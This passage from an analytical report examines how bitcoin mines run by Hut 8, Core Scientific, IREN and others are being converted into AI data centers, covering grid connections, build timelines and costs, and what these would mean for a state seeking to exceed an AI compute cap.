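The five mines total 657 MW, so Genoot's figure of about 700 MW probably includes King Mountain, although that site is a joint venture with its own income from hosting. The five are Hut 8's only large blocks of energized capacity, and none of its AI leases covers them. King Mountain and Vega are therefore better places to look for power that a state could use quickly than River Bend and Beacon Point, the sites that a search of the company's announcements would turn up.

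The site list mixes the two kinds of site because "capacity under management" is another loosely defined term. In August 2025, when Hut 8 (2025) announced four new sites with over 1.5 gigawatts, it said that projects would count as capacity under management once it had commercialized them. An empty field with a signed lease could therefore be counted alongside a working mine.

A government can only requisition what is on its own territory, and three of the mines are in Texas while the other two are in Canada. The Texas mines have 548 MW, enough for about 365 MW of AI computers at 1.5 MW of gross power per megawatt of IT power. Hut 8 shut down the Drumheller mine and later restarted it, so an idle mine may still offer usable power if its owner has kept the grid connection and the equipment.

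Hut 8 is also buying sites that others have already connected to the grid. It has agreed to pay up to $180 million for two energized sites in West Texas owned by affiliates of Poolin, a bitcoin mining business in bankruptcy. At the full 230 MW, that is about $780,000 per megawatt, compared with Bajarin's figure of a few hundred thousand dollars per megawatt to build an air-cooled mine. The premium is probably for the grid connection. Although the sites are energized, they still need final power approvals and more equipment before they can draw 230 MW.

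### Why miners accept interruptible power

A miner decides whether to switch off by comparing the price of electricity with what the machines can earn from it. Hut 8's machines at Vega use 13 joules per terahash (a trillion guesses), so one megawatt-hour, or 3.6 billion joules, is enough for about 277 million terahashes. A group of machines running at 1,000 terahashes per second takes 3.2 days to compute that many. If the group earns $35 a day, an assumed but plausible figure for 2026, each megawatt-hour brings in about $112 of bitcoin. Above that price, the miner earns more by selling the electricity than by using it.

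Wholesale power prices in Texas, though usually far lower, can reach $5,000 per megawatt-hour in a shortage. At that price, a 100 MW mine that has bought its power in advance could sell an hour's supply for $500,000, compared with $11,200 from mining.

Miners in Texas can earn or save money in three ways. They can resell power bought under long-term contracts, as in this example. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, also pays large customers to stand ready to cut their demand at short notice. Finally, miners can avoid most of their transmission charges by predicting when demand on the grid will peak and switching off. A large customer's charges for the year have depended on its demand in four 15-minute periods, the one with the highest grid demand in each month from June to September.

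Riot Platforms, one of the biggest miners in Texas, reported $31.7 million in power credits for August 2023, during a severe heat wave. About $24 million came from reselling power, and most of the rest came from payments for standing ready to cut demand. The 333 bitcoin it mined that month were worth about $9 million. Critics often describe such credits as Texas paying miners to do nothing. That description fits the standby payments better than the resale, because Riot had already bought the power it resold. The month was exceptional, so it is a poor basis for estimating what a mine earns from flexibility in a normal year.

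An AI site loses much more than a mine does by shutting down. Epoch AI's estimate of $2.5 billion for Marble, spread over five years and 65 MW of IT power, comes to about $880 per megawatt-hour the computers could use. With that much capital at stake, an owner would keep running through most of the price peaks at which a miner switches off. Tenants also expect nearly continuous power. A converted mine therefore gives up most of its income from flexibility, pays more for transmission, and draws full power at times when grid operators used to rely on it being off.

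A state in breakout could tolerate power cuts better than a commercial tenant. In the Marble example, 25 four-hour cuts, each followed by a three-hour restart, would lengthen the 148-day run by just over a week if staff had enough warning to save a checkpoint before each cut. Interruptible power is good enough for a forbidden training run unless the cuts are very frequent or last for weeks. A government could also order the operator to cut off other customers instead.

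### Using a mine's connection for AI

Large grid connections often remain in place after their original use ends. Genoot's team built its first site, a bitcoin mine, at a former DuPont sodium plant in Niagara Falls, New York, which already had a 50 MW substation. The terms of the connection determine whether the next owner may replace the mining machines with AI chips without a new grid study.

The case for skipping a new study is strongest when the mine has *firm* service, the right to draw its full load at all times. If the AI site uses the same substation and stays below the mine's limit, the old study still covers the worst case. ERCOT's rules on large-load studies also depend mainly on size. They apply to new loads of 75 MW or more and to existing sites that grow by at least that much, so replacing a mine with an AI site of the same load would not trigger a study on size alone.

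A connection that depends on the mine switching off may not support an AI hall that runs continuously. If the planners assumed that a 200 MW mine would drop to 10 MW on the hottest afternoons, they may never have checked whether the grid could supply 200 MW at those times. An AI hall that draws 200 MW through the peak would then add 190 MW to the load they planned for, even though the contracted capacity is the same. The owner would need to have the connection studied again as firm service, install generators or batteries for the peak hours, or accept the same cuts as the miner.

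A utility can reasonably ask for new simulations of how a converted site would affect the grid, even if the site's maximum demand has not changed. An AI cluster's demand swings rapidly, and data centers with backup supplies may leave the grid all at once when the voltage dips. In July 2024 a line fault in northern Virginia led data centers to disconnect about 1,500 MW of load within moments, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid.

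Texas tightened its rules for new grid connections in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which covers loads of 75 MW or more. Beacon Point and IREN's Sweetwater campus both far exceed that threshold. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. These requirements should remove some of the speculative projects that Genoot complained about. Large loads connected after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility cut them off in the rare grid emergencies when it would otherwise have to black out other customers. A mine connected earlier may escape that requirement if it keeps its existing connection, which would be another reason to convert a mine rather than build a new site.

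Beacon Point has faced regulatory review. After Governor Greg Abbott sent a letter about large loads in 2026, an analyst asked whether existing plans would protect the campus from new requirements. Genoot did not claim they would, but said Hut 8 was ready to work with the regulators and that its application already addressed many of the governor's points, including grid reliability, water and noise. In November, Zacks Equity Research reported that management expected a regulatory audit to end in December and a final classification on December 17, which would help finance the second phase. By then, Hut 8 had leased the whole campus and counted all 1,000 MW as under construction.

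A state in breakout could waive the audit, the study fee and the wait for a ruling, but it would still face the risks that the study is meant to prevent. Adding one 100 MW site to a large grid without a study would carry little risk, especially if the mine had drawn the same power for years. Converting dozens of mines in the same region at once would be more dangerous, because the lines there might overload at peak demand, and a single fault could knock many of the new clusters offline together.

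## Core Scientific: conversions dated by permits, satellite images and earnings calls

Core Scientific has turned bitcoin mines at Denton, Texas, and Marble, North Carolina, into working AI data centers, and it is rebuilding a third mine at Pecos, Texas. Denton went from the start of construction to 262 MW of IT power in about 20 months. Marble, at 65 MW, took about 22 months from announcement to full handover. Outsiders can check these dates against permits and satellite images, but the timelines are those of a commercial builder, who needs permits and has to satisfy a tenant. A state in breakout could avoid some of the delays but not others, depending on their cause.

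### How Epoch AI dates a build

Epoch AI dates a build by combining satellite images, permits and company statements. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are blurry but frequent, and show roughly when a builder cleared the land and put on the roofs. Sharper commercial images show the cooling units around the halls. Their type, number and fan size indicate how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much power its IT equipment can use. Permits often give the number of buildings, the planned dates and the size of the backup generators.

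Going by manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be twice or half what Epoch AI's model predicts. The model's predictions have been between 77% and 118% of the figures available for comparison, but this is a generous test because Epoch AI tuned the model on those figures. Epoch AI also estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a 262 MW site, that would mean a range of 187 to 367 MW.

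The error for Denton should be much smaller, because Core Scientific has published the site's megawatts. The company also reported that it was billing CoreWeave for 437 MW in total in mid-July 2026, which allows a rough check. If its finished halls elsewhere accounted for 183 MW, as their planned sizes suggest, Denton had about 254 MW, within 3% of Epoch AI's figure.

The dates can also be late, because an image or an earnings call proves only that the builder had reached a stage by that day. Epoch AI lists just two high-resolution images of Denton and one of Marble. It dates the delivery of Marble's first two halls to March 13, 2026, but Core Scientific's chief operating officer, Matt Brown, said the company had delivered them by the end of 2025, according to the call transcript in MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). A lag like this, of more than two months, makes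 the builder look slower than it was.

### Denton, stage by stage

Denton opened in 2021 as a bitcoin mine, and construction stopped the next year. In November 2024 the city council approved the conversion to AI. The agreement raised the site's access to power from 297 to 394 MW and its leased land from 31 to 78 acres, according to TheEnergyMag's *Core Converts Denton Bitcoin Mine to HPC, Secures Expansion Capacity* (2024). The stages below come from Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*.

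| Date | IT power (MW) | Months from start | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 2024 | 0 | 0 | State construction record |
| May 31, 2025 | 8 | 7 | Company disclosure |
| December 31, 2025 | 67 | 14 | Company disclosure |
| March 2, 2026 | 131 | 16 | Satellite image and earnings call |
| July 3, 2026 | 262 | 20 | Satellite image and earnings call |
| May 31, 2027 (scheduled) | 282 | 31 | State construction record |

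The starting date is uncertain because it comes from a project registration with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, and the city council did not approve the expansion until later that month. In March 2026 Brown said the company had broken ground on five sites for CoreWeave, including Denton, over the previous 14 months. If work at Denton began at the start of that period, in January 2025, the 262 MW took 18 months.

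The first 67 MW took 14 months, and the next 195 MW took six because crews were working on several buildings at once. A state that wanted only 50 MW would still have to wait for the first large hall, which took over a year, so the average of about 13 MW a month (262 MW over 20 months) would be a poor guide to its wait.

### How much was a retrofit?

The Texas record describes the project as a conversion of existing mining buildings, with further construction around a neighboring gas power plant. Core Scientific has not published how much of the project is conversion and how much is new construction, but most of the evidence points to new buildings. The company more than doubled its land, and in the summer of 2025 its contractors were waiting to pour concrete, which finished halls would hardly need.

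The campus is split into Denton North, which has three buildings with 90 MW, and Denton South, which has four with 172 MW. If the northern buildings are old mining halls and the southern ones are new, about a third of the capacity came from retrofits. That split is a guess based on which part the company finished first. The true share could be lower, since Core Scientific had to write off demolitions and may have torn down old mining buildings that appear on the plans.

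An eighth building is a clearer example of a retrofit. The state record lists a $110 million fit-out of an existing 27,678-square-foot building, scheduled from September 2026 to May 2027. Epoch AI expects it to add 20 MW, at $5.5 million per megawatt if the permit covers all the equipment. The scheduled nine months would be less than half the time the main campus took, but the work is not yet complete. The record does not show that the building ever held mining machines.

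Some of the power was also new. At a gross-to-IT ratio of 1.5, the mine's original 297 MW would support 198 MW of AI computers, more than Denton had in March 2026. The original supply could therefore have covered the first 16 months of the project, provided the mine's equipment could deliver all of it. The full campus needed more, and Core Scientific agreed to pay for the grid connection, which the city expected to include two new substations on the site, according to the American Public Power Association. The city's utility was also assessing the effect on the transmission system and expected to finish any improvements by 2029.

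A city council member noted in a post quoted by KERA News (2024) that Denton's load also changed from variable to firm. But all seven buildings were running by July 2026, long before the 2029 date, so Core Scientific did not have to wait for the last of the grid work.

### Delays, and how fast the chips went in

Heavy rain and wind in the summer of 2025 delayed construction by about 60 days, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarized in TheEnergyMag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas*. Design changes then added to the delay, and completion slipped by several months.

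The design changed partly because the chips changed. Brown said that Core Scientific began its work for CoreWeave with H100s, then had to adapt its halls to several newer generations of Nvidia racks while building them. A state that already owned its chips would know what to build for and could avoid most of these changes. Weather would still affect the work if the state had to pour foundations, but it would affect a hall retrofit less.

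Once the halls were ready, installation was quick. TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* relays a report by The Information, whose reporters had read CoreWeave's internal messages. Only a few racks had arrived at Denton as of November 2025. By the end of December, CoreWeave had installed more than 16,000 GPUs, the chips that do the AI computation. On one day it brought over 2,000 online, or about 28 racks at 72 GPUs per rack.

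The average pace was between about 270 and 520 GPUs a day, depending on when in November the work started. The whole campus holds about 100,000 GPUs, by Epoch AI's figures. Filling it would take seven weeks at the best day's pace, or six months to a year at the average. CoreWeave may have sped up afterwards. Brown said in early March that Denton was supporting more than 50,000 GPUs. If all of those were in place, CoreWeave would have added about 560 a day since December. These were new chips. A state would probably need longer, because it would have to disconnect chips from another data center, move them and test them again.

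CoreWeave's messages also suggest that a hall can be billable while nearly empty. Epoch AI counts 8,000 H100-equivalents at Denton from the end of May 2025, when the first 8 MW became billable, but only a few racks appear in the messages as late as November. Epoch AI's figure for the end of December is 65,000 H100-equivalents, or about 26,000 GPUs, while the messages put the number at about 16,000. The messages may cover only part of the site. Even so, December 2025 is a safer date than May for the start of large-scale computing at Denton, which puts that milestone 14 months from the start of the project instead of seven.

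### Why the cost is $6.1 billion or $9.9 billion

Estimates of Denton's cost differ by billions of dollars. Before the council vote, Government Technology's *$4B Bitcoin to AI Data Center Project Eyed in Denton, Texas* put the conversion at $4 billion. The city then announced a cost of up to $6.1 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Core Scientific plans to upgrade Denton, Texas data center*. Epoch AI estimates $9.9 billion for the 262 MW now running.

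Epoch AI's total includes the chips. Epoch assumes that each gigawatt of IT power requires $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. For Denton, that comes to about $6.8 billion for computing equipment and $3.1 billion for construction.

The $6.1 billion is too high to be the cost of the site without chips. Core Scientific's chief financial officer, Jim Nygaard, put the infrastructure for the whole 590 MW CoreWeave program at $5 billion to $5.5 billion. Denton's share by capacity would be about $2.2 billion to $2.4 billion. The company expects its next halls to cost more, at $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, according to AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Core Scientific Inc Earnings Call* (2026). Even at that rate, Denton without chips would cost about $3 billion.

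The city's figure therefore probably includes some of the tenant's computers. The city called it a "real property investment", which suits buildings better than servers, but also linked it to the computing equipment that the tenant would add. If the figure does include computers, the $3.8 billion difference between the two totals is more likely due to an early estimate that left out some equipment or assumed cheaper equipment, and is not the price of the chips. For a state that already had its chips, the relevant cost is the $2 billion to $3 billion for the site.

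### Marble: a smaller site, but not a faster one

Core Scientific announced the Marble conversion on June 25, 2024, and planned to begin work there in the second half of that year. The company says it delivered two of the three data halls, with 36 MW, by the end of 2025. On May 6, 2026, it said it had handed over all 65 MW. The first two halls took 18 months from the announcement, and the whole site took 22.

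These times include planning as well as construction. If crews broke ground in January 2025, the earliest date that fits Brown's remark, the first halls took up to 12 months to build and the whole site up to 16. A state could do much of the planning before it broke a compute cap, so the construction time is the better estimate of how long a conversion would take in a breakout.

Marble is a quarter of Denton's size, yet it took nearly as long to convert. Both sites had their first substantial capacity about a year after construction began. A state with enough workers and equipment would therefore gain little speed by choosing a small mine.

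### The CoreWeave program, and the gap between energized and billable

As of September 30, 2026, Core Scientific was billing for 485 MW of its 590 MW CoreWeave program, up from 395 MW three months earlier (Core Scientific, 2026). The remaining 100 MW or so was apparently all at Dalton, Georgia, where crews were testing the equipment. Management expects to deliver this capacity by early 2027, according to MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026).

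The table breaks down the March 2026 gap between about 350 MW energized and nearly 200 MW billing, using Brown's remarks about each site and later announcements. All figures are approximate megawatts of IT power.

| Site | Planned | Billing, March 2026 | Energized but not billing, March 2026 | Billing, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denton | 262 | 131 | 41 | 262 |
| Marble | 65 | 36 | 29 | 65 |
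| Muskogee, Oklahoma | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Dalton, Georgia | 175 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Austin, Texas | 18 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 590 | 185 | 170 | 485 |

The 170 MW in between was in *commissioning*, the testing done after a building first receives power. Crews test the equipment in each hall, then run it together to see whether power and cooling work as a system. Brown said this takes roughly 90 days.

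Later figures fit his estimate. Core Scientific had energized 213 MW by the end of 2025, and 90 days later it was billing for 225 MW. Some halls took longer. Marble's third hall had power before the end of 2025, but the company did not plan to deliver it until the second quarter of 2026. A state could shorten this stage by testing with its own chips instead of dummy loads, at the risk of ruining some of them if a pipe leaked or a pump failed. Skipping the tests would be unwise, since a cooling fault could stop the whole cluster.

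The program also allows a rough comparison between former mines and new sites. Brown called Denton and Marble "brownfield" expansions, meaning that they reused developed sites, and called Muskogee and Dalton "greenfield" campuses. The company broke ground on all four within the same 14 months. By the same day in May 2026, it had handed over both Dalton's first 30 MW and the last of Marble, according to MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). It had substantially completed Muskogee and Denton by July. The former mines were not noticeably faster to build, so their advantage must come mainly from skipping the wait for a grid connection.

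### Pecos: replacing 300 MW of mining

At Pecos, Core Scientific is replacing about 300 MW of mining with 200 MW of leasable AI capacity. The first phase is a new 431,000-square-foot building on the same site, with 185 MW. Crews were doing early earthworks in March 2026 and foundations by May. By late July they were putting up the structure, and major equipment had begun to arrive.

Management at first promised the initial capacity for early 2027. On the November call, transcribed in Benzinga's *Core Scientific Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Adam Sullivan said the site was on schedule for the first half of 2027. That would be 10 to 16 months after the early earthworks, close to the time the first large halls at Denton and Marble took. The company had ordered the equipment with the longest delivery times in advance, and it started building without waiting for a tenant.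 AMD signed up only in July 2026, when construction was well under way.

Air permits could still cause a delay. In November, Core Scientific did not yet have them for the backup generators at Pecos, though it expected the generators to qualify under a simplified procedure. A state could waive the permits or do without the generators.

Core Scientific expects to stop all mining in the last quarter of 2026. If it switches off the machines at Pecos before the new hall opens, up to 300 MW of connected power could stand idle for months, as at River Bend.

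Sullivan has argued that people overstate power as a bottleneck, and that experienced contractors and long-lead equipment are often harder to get. He was promoting his company's skill as a builder, but its plans support his claim. Core Scientific bought the Hunt County site even though the site still needed a substation and would not receive power until 2027, because construction would take about that long anyway.

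In 2025 the five CoreWeave sites employed an average of 3,300 workers, who put in more than 5 million hours. Brown has said the company could in theory build 500 MW in a year. Its billable capacity rose from 120 to 485 MW in the first nine months of 2026, close to that pace, but much of the increase came from halls that crews had started in 2025. A state that began with empty land beside a mine's substation would have no such halls to finish, and would probably wait about a year for its first large one even with the power already there.

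## IREN: graphics chips in mining halls and new liquid-cooled buildings

IREN, an Australian-registered company that mined bitcoin in Canada and Texas, has tried both main ways of turning a mine into an AI site. In British Columbia, it is replacing mining ASICs with air-cooled GPUs inside its existing halls. At Childress, Texas, it is adding four new liquid-cooled buildings, Horizon 1 to 4, on the campus of its largest mine. The retrofits came into service sooner and in small stages, but by the end of September 2026 they totaled only a little over 40 MW of IT power, less than the 50 MW of the one Horizon building then in use.

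The same managers ran both projects and bought from the same chip designer, so fewer things differ between them than between projects at two different companies. But the comparison relies almost entirely on figures from IREN, which attracts investors partly through its reputation for building fast.

### Air-cooled chips in British Columbia

IREN's three mines in the province have about 160 MW of gross power: 80 MW at Mackenzie, 50 MW at Prince George and 30 MW at Canal Flats. In August 2025 IREN reported that retrofits at Prince George were on schedule and that it expected about 9,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs over the coming months. It was already earning $2.4 million a month from a small number of AI chips. By February 2026 IREN had expanded its plan to about 63,000 GPUs across the three sites by the end of the year, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026).

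IREN's results releases contain much more about chips and contracts than about the halls, but the hardware determines most of the work of converting them. Crews have to replace the mining machines with server racks, rewire the hall and filter its air. They may need to upgrade the fans, but they don't have to install coolant pipes or chillers.

An air-cooled Blackwell server holds eight GPUs and draws about 14 kilowatts at full load. Fans can still cool a rack with two of these servers. H100 servers draw about 10 kilowatts, so fans can cool them too, and customers still want them. IREN recently signed an H100 contract at twice the price of an earlier one at Prince George, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's latest quarter.

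IREN's retrofitted mining halls at Prince George cannot house Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 liquid-cooled Blackwell chips, so the company built a new liquid-cooled building there for these racks.

At Mackenzie, as at Marble, the chips cost far more than the building work. IREN borrowed $2.4 billion for Mackenzie's air-cooled expansion, which covers 90% of the price of the GPUs, according to its August *Form 8-K* (2026). The GPUs therefore cost about $2.7 billion. Building 80 MW of halls would cost $640 million, less than a quarter of the price of the GPUs, even at $8 million per megawatt, the top of Bajarin's range for a basic liquid-cooled site. An air-cooled retrofit should cost less because it needs no new shell or liquid cooling plant.

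### How fast the retrofits came into service

Outsiders can estimate the pace of IREN's construction from its revenue, which rises as chips begin operating. At the end of June 2026, before Horizon 1 opened, the company had 41 MW of IT power in operation and annualized AI revenue of about $500 million, or $12.2 million per megawatt per year. The last column below divides each quarter's AI revenue by that rate. The September 2026 figure leaves out $65 million of lease income, which came largely from Horizon 1.

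| Quarter ended | AI revenue ($ million) | Mining revenue ($ million) | Implied average IT power, without Horizon 1 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 7 | 233 | 2 |
| December 2025 | 17 | 167 | 6 |
| March 2026 | 34 | 111 | 11 |
| June 2026 | 71 | 67 | 23 |
| September 2026 | 200 | 28 | 44 |

The method assumes a constant price per megawatt, which is only roughly true, but its result can be checked for the last quarter. 金融界 reports that IREN's operating capacity rose from 41 to 93 MW. Horizon 1 accounts for 50 MW of the rise, which leaves 43 of the 93 MW for everything else, almost the same as the 44 MW in the table. The 43 MW is an upper limit for the retrofits, because some of it may be in the new liquid-cooled building at Prince George.

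The halls were useful early, with an average of 11 MW running about seven months after IREN described the Prince George retrofits as under way. Capacity then grew by about 30 MW between the middle of the March quarter and the end of June, or nearly 7 MW a month.

Growth almost stopped over the summer, when IREN added only about 2 MW outside Horizon 1. At roughly 2 kilowatts per GPU, including network equipment, 43 MW would support about 21,000 GPUs, a third of the number planned for the province. Much of the remainder is at Mackenzie, where IREN expects most of the new capacity in late December 2026 or early 2027, according to *IREN-Aktie springt zweistellig hoch* (2026), a German report on the results. If IREN meets that schedule, the program will have taken at least 16 months from August 2025.

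That is slow for a route that reuses the building, but converting the halls may not have caused the delay. IREN announced the loan for Mackenzie's GPUs only in late August 2026, and it could hardly fill the halls before it had the chips. Its revenue shows when chips began to earn money, but not how much of the earlier time went to wiring and how much to waiting for lenders, customers and Nvidia. A state with suitable chips in storage would avoid those waits, so it might convert halls faster than IREN's 7 MW a month.

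### The old halls at Childress

IREN plans to use the same method in Texas. In May 2026 it announced a five-year, $3.4 billion contract to run air-cooled Blackwell GPUs for Nvidia in 60 MW of existing data centers at Childress (IREN, 2026). It aims to bring them into service from early 2027, at least eight months after the announcement.

The price suggests that Nvidia considers a former mining hall good enough for its chips. It will pay about $11.3 million per megawatt per year, compared with $9.7 million per megawatt of IT power in Microsoft's contract for the Horizon buildings. The two prices are not directly comparable, since AI computing became more expensive in the six months between the contracts. Nvidia is also IREN's partner in a wider plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centers, so it may have had reasons to pay more. Still, it designed the chips and knows what conditions they need.

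### Horizon 1, and why it was late

IREN first promised the Horizon 1 building for the second half of 2025, but Microsoft did not accept it until August 13, 2026, at least seven months late. The building has 50 MW of IT power and is the first of four that IREN is to deliver under a five-year, $9.7 billion contract, according to IREN (2026).

The original 2025 delivery date was unrealistic. IREN broke ground in June 2025, 金融界 reports, which left about six months to build the hall and start up its chips, while the first large halls at Denton took around 14. The contract with Microsoft, signed in November 2025, moved delivery into 2026. When IREN told investors in February 2026 that construction of all four buildings was "progressing to schedule", it was using the new schedule, and the statement concealed the earlier delay.

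IREN now advertises that it went from groundbreaking to a working GB300 cluster in 14 months, faster than an industry norm of 18 months that excludes the chips. The claim holds up reasonably well. 金融界's report says the work ended in November 2026, which must be a mistake, because 14 months from June 2025 is August 2026, when Microsoft took over the building.

IREN's income also fits the August date. Microsoft's contract is worth an average of $1.94 billion a year for four equal buildings, or $485 million each. From August 13 to the end of September, one building would earn $65 million, the same as the lease income IREN reported for the quarter. The match could be partly coincidence, since the total may include other leases, but this much rent would be hard to explain if the building had opened in November.

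The other three Horizon buildings are also behind schedule. In late August, IREN was testing Horizon 2, had Horizon 3 and 4 in "late-stage construction", and expected to deliver all three by the end of the year. In November it moved its target for annual AI revenue, which depends on these buildings and on Mackenzie, to January 2027 or possibly the end of February. Co-chief executive Daniel Roberts attributed the delay to "a customer-requested design change and supplier timing" (quoted in Kollmann, *IREN Stock Pops After Q1 AI Cloud Revenue Nearly Triples*). He confirmed on the earnings call that the customer was Microsoft. IBTimes AU's *IREN Stock Rebounds 23% From 52-Week Low* (2026) identifies the design change as a network upgrade at the Texas site.

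Roberts had an interest in blaming the customer, but his explanation is plausible because Core Scientific also had to redesign halls for its tenant. The delay may be longer than he suggested, however. Two days after the results, EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) reported that completion could slip by weeks or months. Microsoft was separately reviewing projects with IREN and two other providers, and dropping some developments it considered risky.

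If IREN delivers the last building by the end of February 2027, it will have completed 200 MW in about 20 months, close to Denton's 262 MW in the same time.

Building quickly at Childress also required many workers. Roberts thanked more than 3,000 people for their work on Horizon 1, some of whom presumably worked on the other buildings too. Core Scientific averaged about as many workers across five sites in 2025.

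### Moving 750 MW from mining to AI

The Childress campus has a 750 MW grid connection, which mining machines and AI halls can share. The simplest plan would therefore be to keep mining while crews put up a new building, then switch off just enough machines to power it. At 1.5 MW of gross power per megawatt of IT power, each Horizon building needs about 75 MW. The four would take 300 MW and the retrofit for Nvidia another 60 MW, leaving about 390 MW for mining or more AI halls.

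IREN has shut down its mines much faster than it has opened AI halls. Its computing rate for mining fell from 45.3 to 8.8 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second in the year to September 2026, according to *IREN Aktie* (2026), a German investor report. Its quarterly output of coins fell by about the same proportion, from 2,039 to 402. If its machines use 15 joules per terahash, slightly more than Hut 8's at Vega, its mining load dropped from about 680 MW to 130 MW.

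At most 160 MW of the earlier load was in British Columbia, so Childress must have used at least 520 MW for mining. A year later, all of IREN's mining used only 130 MW. Even if every remaining machine was at Childress, mining and Horizon 1 together drew little more than 200 MW there. Over 500 MW of the connection was therefore not being used for computing, apart from whatever Horizon 2 drew during its tests. Part of the drop in mining may be temporary, because Texas miners often switch off on summer afternoons, but IREN was also scrapping machines.

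In the last quarter of 2025, IREN wrote off $31.8 million of mining hardware because it was switching to GPUs in British Columbia. In the second quarter of 2026 it wrote off $450.4 million, mainly on machines it was retiring to make way for AI. The much larger sum suggests that the shutdown of mining machines had by then reached Childress, where most of them were. IREN expects to have largely finished the shutdown by December 31, 2026, as wallstreet-online's *IREN verliert 17 Prozent* (2026) reports.

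Retrofits give IREN one reason to clear mining halls early, since a crew can't refit a room full of running machines. But retrofits don't explain the scale of the shutdown, because the Horizon buildings are new and the Nvidia contract covers only 60 MW. Low mining income was probably another cause, with bitcoin at around $61,000 in November. A government that seized Childress in October 2026 would have found hundreds of megawatts of connected power and one finished liquid-cooled hall, already full of Microsoft's GPUs. The old mining halls would have been the quickest place to put more chips.

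### Sweetwater is a new campus

IREN's largest connected site, the first phase of its Sweetwater campus in Texas, was never used for mining. Its 1.4-gigawatt grid connection is nearly twice the size of the one at Childress. IREN energized the site on schedule by May 2026, according to *IREN Limited Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, a machine-generated summary in which the site's name appears incorrectly as "Week One".

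No large mine could have run at Sweetwater before the power arrived, and by then IREN was retiring its mining machines. IREN's mines used 680 MW at their peak, which fits within the connections at Childress and in British Columbia alone.

Sweetwater might still be more valuable to a state in breakout than any mine, because it has power but no existing load to remove or old halls to refit. The full 1.4 gigawatts may not be available at once, since IREN warns investors that utilities and grid operators can require a site to increase its load gradually.

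The site's size makes IREN's totals a poor measure of what mines can provide. The company claims more than 5 gigawatts of secured power, but its former mines account for only 910 MW of that, or about 18%. A site in Oklahoma accounts for another 1.6 gigawatts, due to arrive in stages from 2028. IREN aims to have 1.2 gigawatts of gross AI capacity in 2027. Even if it converted its old mines completely, at least 290 MW would have to come from new campuses such as Sweetwater.

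### Which route was faster?

The table separates what IREN had running from what it still expects.

| | Air-cooled retrofits, British Columbia | Horizon buildings, Childress |
|---|---|---|
| Planned size | About 160 MW gross | 200 MW of IT power |
| Planned GPUs | About 63,000 | About 77,000 |
| GPUs per rack | About 16 (estimate) | 72 |
| First sizable capacity | About 11 MW after 7 months | 50 MW after 14 months |
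| Running, September 30, 2026 | Up to 43 MW of IT power | 50 MW of IT power |
| Remainder expected | Late December 2026 or early 2027 | January or February 2027 |

For air-cooled chips, a retrofit is the faster way to get the first few thousand GPUs running. IREN's results do not show that it is faster for a large program, because the company's retrofit and Horizon programs are due to finish within weeks of each other. Their timelines also start at different stages, since IREN had already begun the retrofits when it described them in August 2025, while the Horizon count starts at groundbreaking. IREN's GB300 racks do not allow a comparison because the company put them in new buildings at both Childress and Prince George.

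At 16 GPUs per rack instead of 72, a retrofit needs 4.5 times as many racks for the same number of chips. Horizon 1's roughly 19,000 GPUs fill about 270 racks and would need 1,200 in a mining hall. Mines usually have enough space, but spreading the chips out hampers training. All 72 chips in a GB300 rack exchange data over very fast links, whereas in an air-cooled server only eight do, and the rest of the traffic has to use a slower network. Large models can still be trained this way. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on up to 16,000 H100s in eight-chip servers, using about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is already above the two lowest of the proposed caps.

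The retrofits may even fit more GPUs per megawatt of grid power than the new buildings. IREN's plan for British Columbia implies about 390 GPUs per gross megawatt, compared with about 260 in the Horizon buildings at the 1.5 ratio. Air-cooled Blackwell chips draw less power each, and fans in a cool climate use less than chillers in Texas. However, the British Columbia figure is based only on a plan and includes some older or liquid-cooled chips. IREN has also found that the air-cooled halls will not use all the power at the three sites, and it intends to add liquid-cooled units there in 2027 to use the "headroom".

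A retrofit is also much harder to check from outside. Satellite images can date a new building such as Horizon 1, but they show little when a crew replaces the mining machines in a shed with servers, because the roof and fans may look the same. The dates for British Columbia therefore rest on IREN's own reports, while Microsoft's acceptance and rent support the date for Horizon 1. Inspectors looking for a hidden cluster would face the same difficulty, which makes an air-cooled retrofit attractive to a state that owned older chips and wanted to keep its breakout secret for the first few months.

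## Other conversions, and how long conversion takes

Core Scientific's Denton campus and IREN's first new hall at Childress each took about 14 months to get their first large block of AI power. Other mining companies have been slightly faster. In the five projects that have reached this stage and have a known start date, the first large hall took 10 to 14 months. Reaching full power takes 13 to 22 months, though half of those figures are forecasts.

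### The dated cases

In the table, "observed" dates come from satellite images, "reported" dates come from the owner after the event, "estimated" dates are Epoch AI's inferences, and "promised" dates are still in the future. The table counts months from the start of work on the site, except for Riot's 191 MW project, where the count starts at the lease announcement.

| Project (owner) | Form | IT power (MW) | Start | First large hall | Full power | Months to first hall | Months to full power |
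|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helios Phase I, Texas (Galaxy) | Retrofit and new construction | 133 | May 2025, observed | April to June 2026, reported | June 2026, reported | 10–13 | 13 |
| Lake Mariner CB-1 and CB-2, New York (TeraWulf) | Rebuild on site | 58 | October 2024, observed | October 2025, reported | March 2026, estimated | 12 | 18 |
| Lake Mariner CB-3 to CB-5 (TeraWulf) | Rebuild on site | 378 | June 2025, observed | May 2026, estimated | March 2027, estimated | 12 | 22 |
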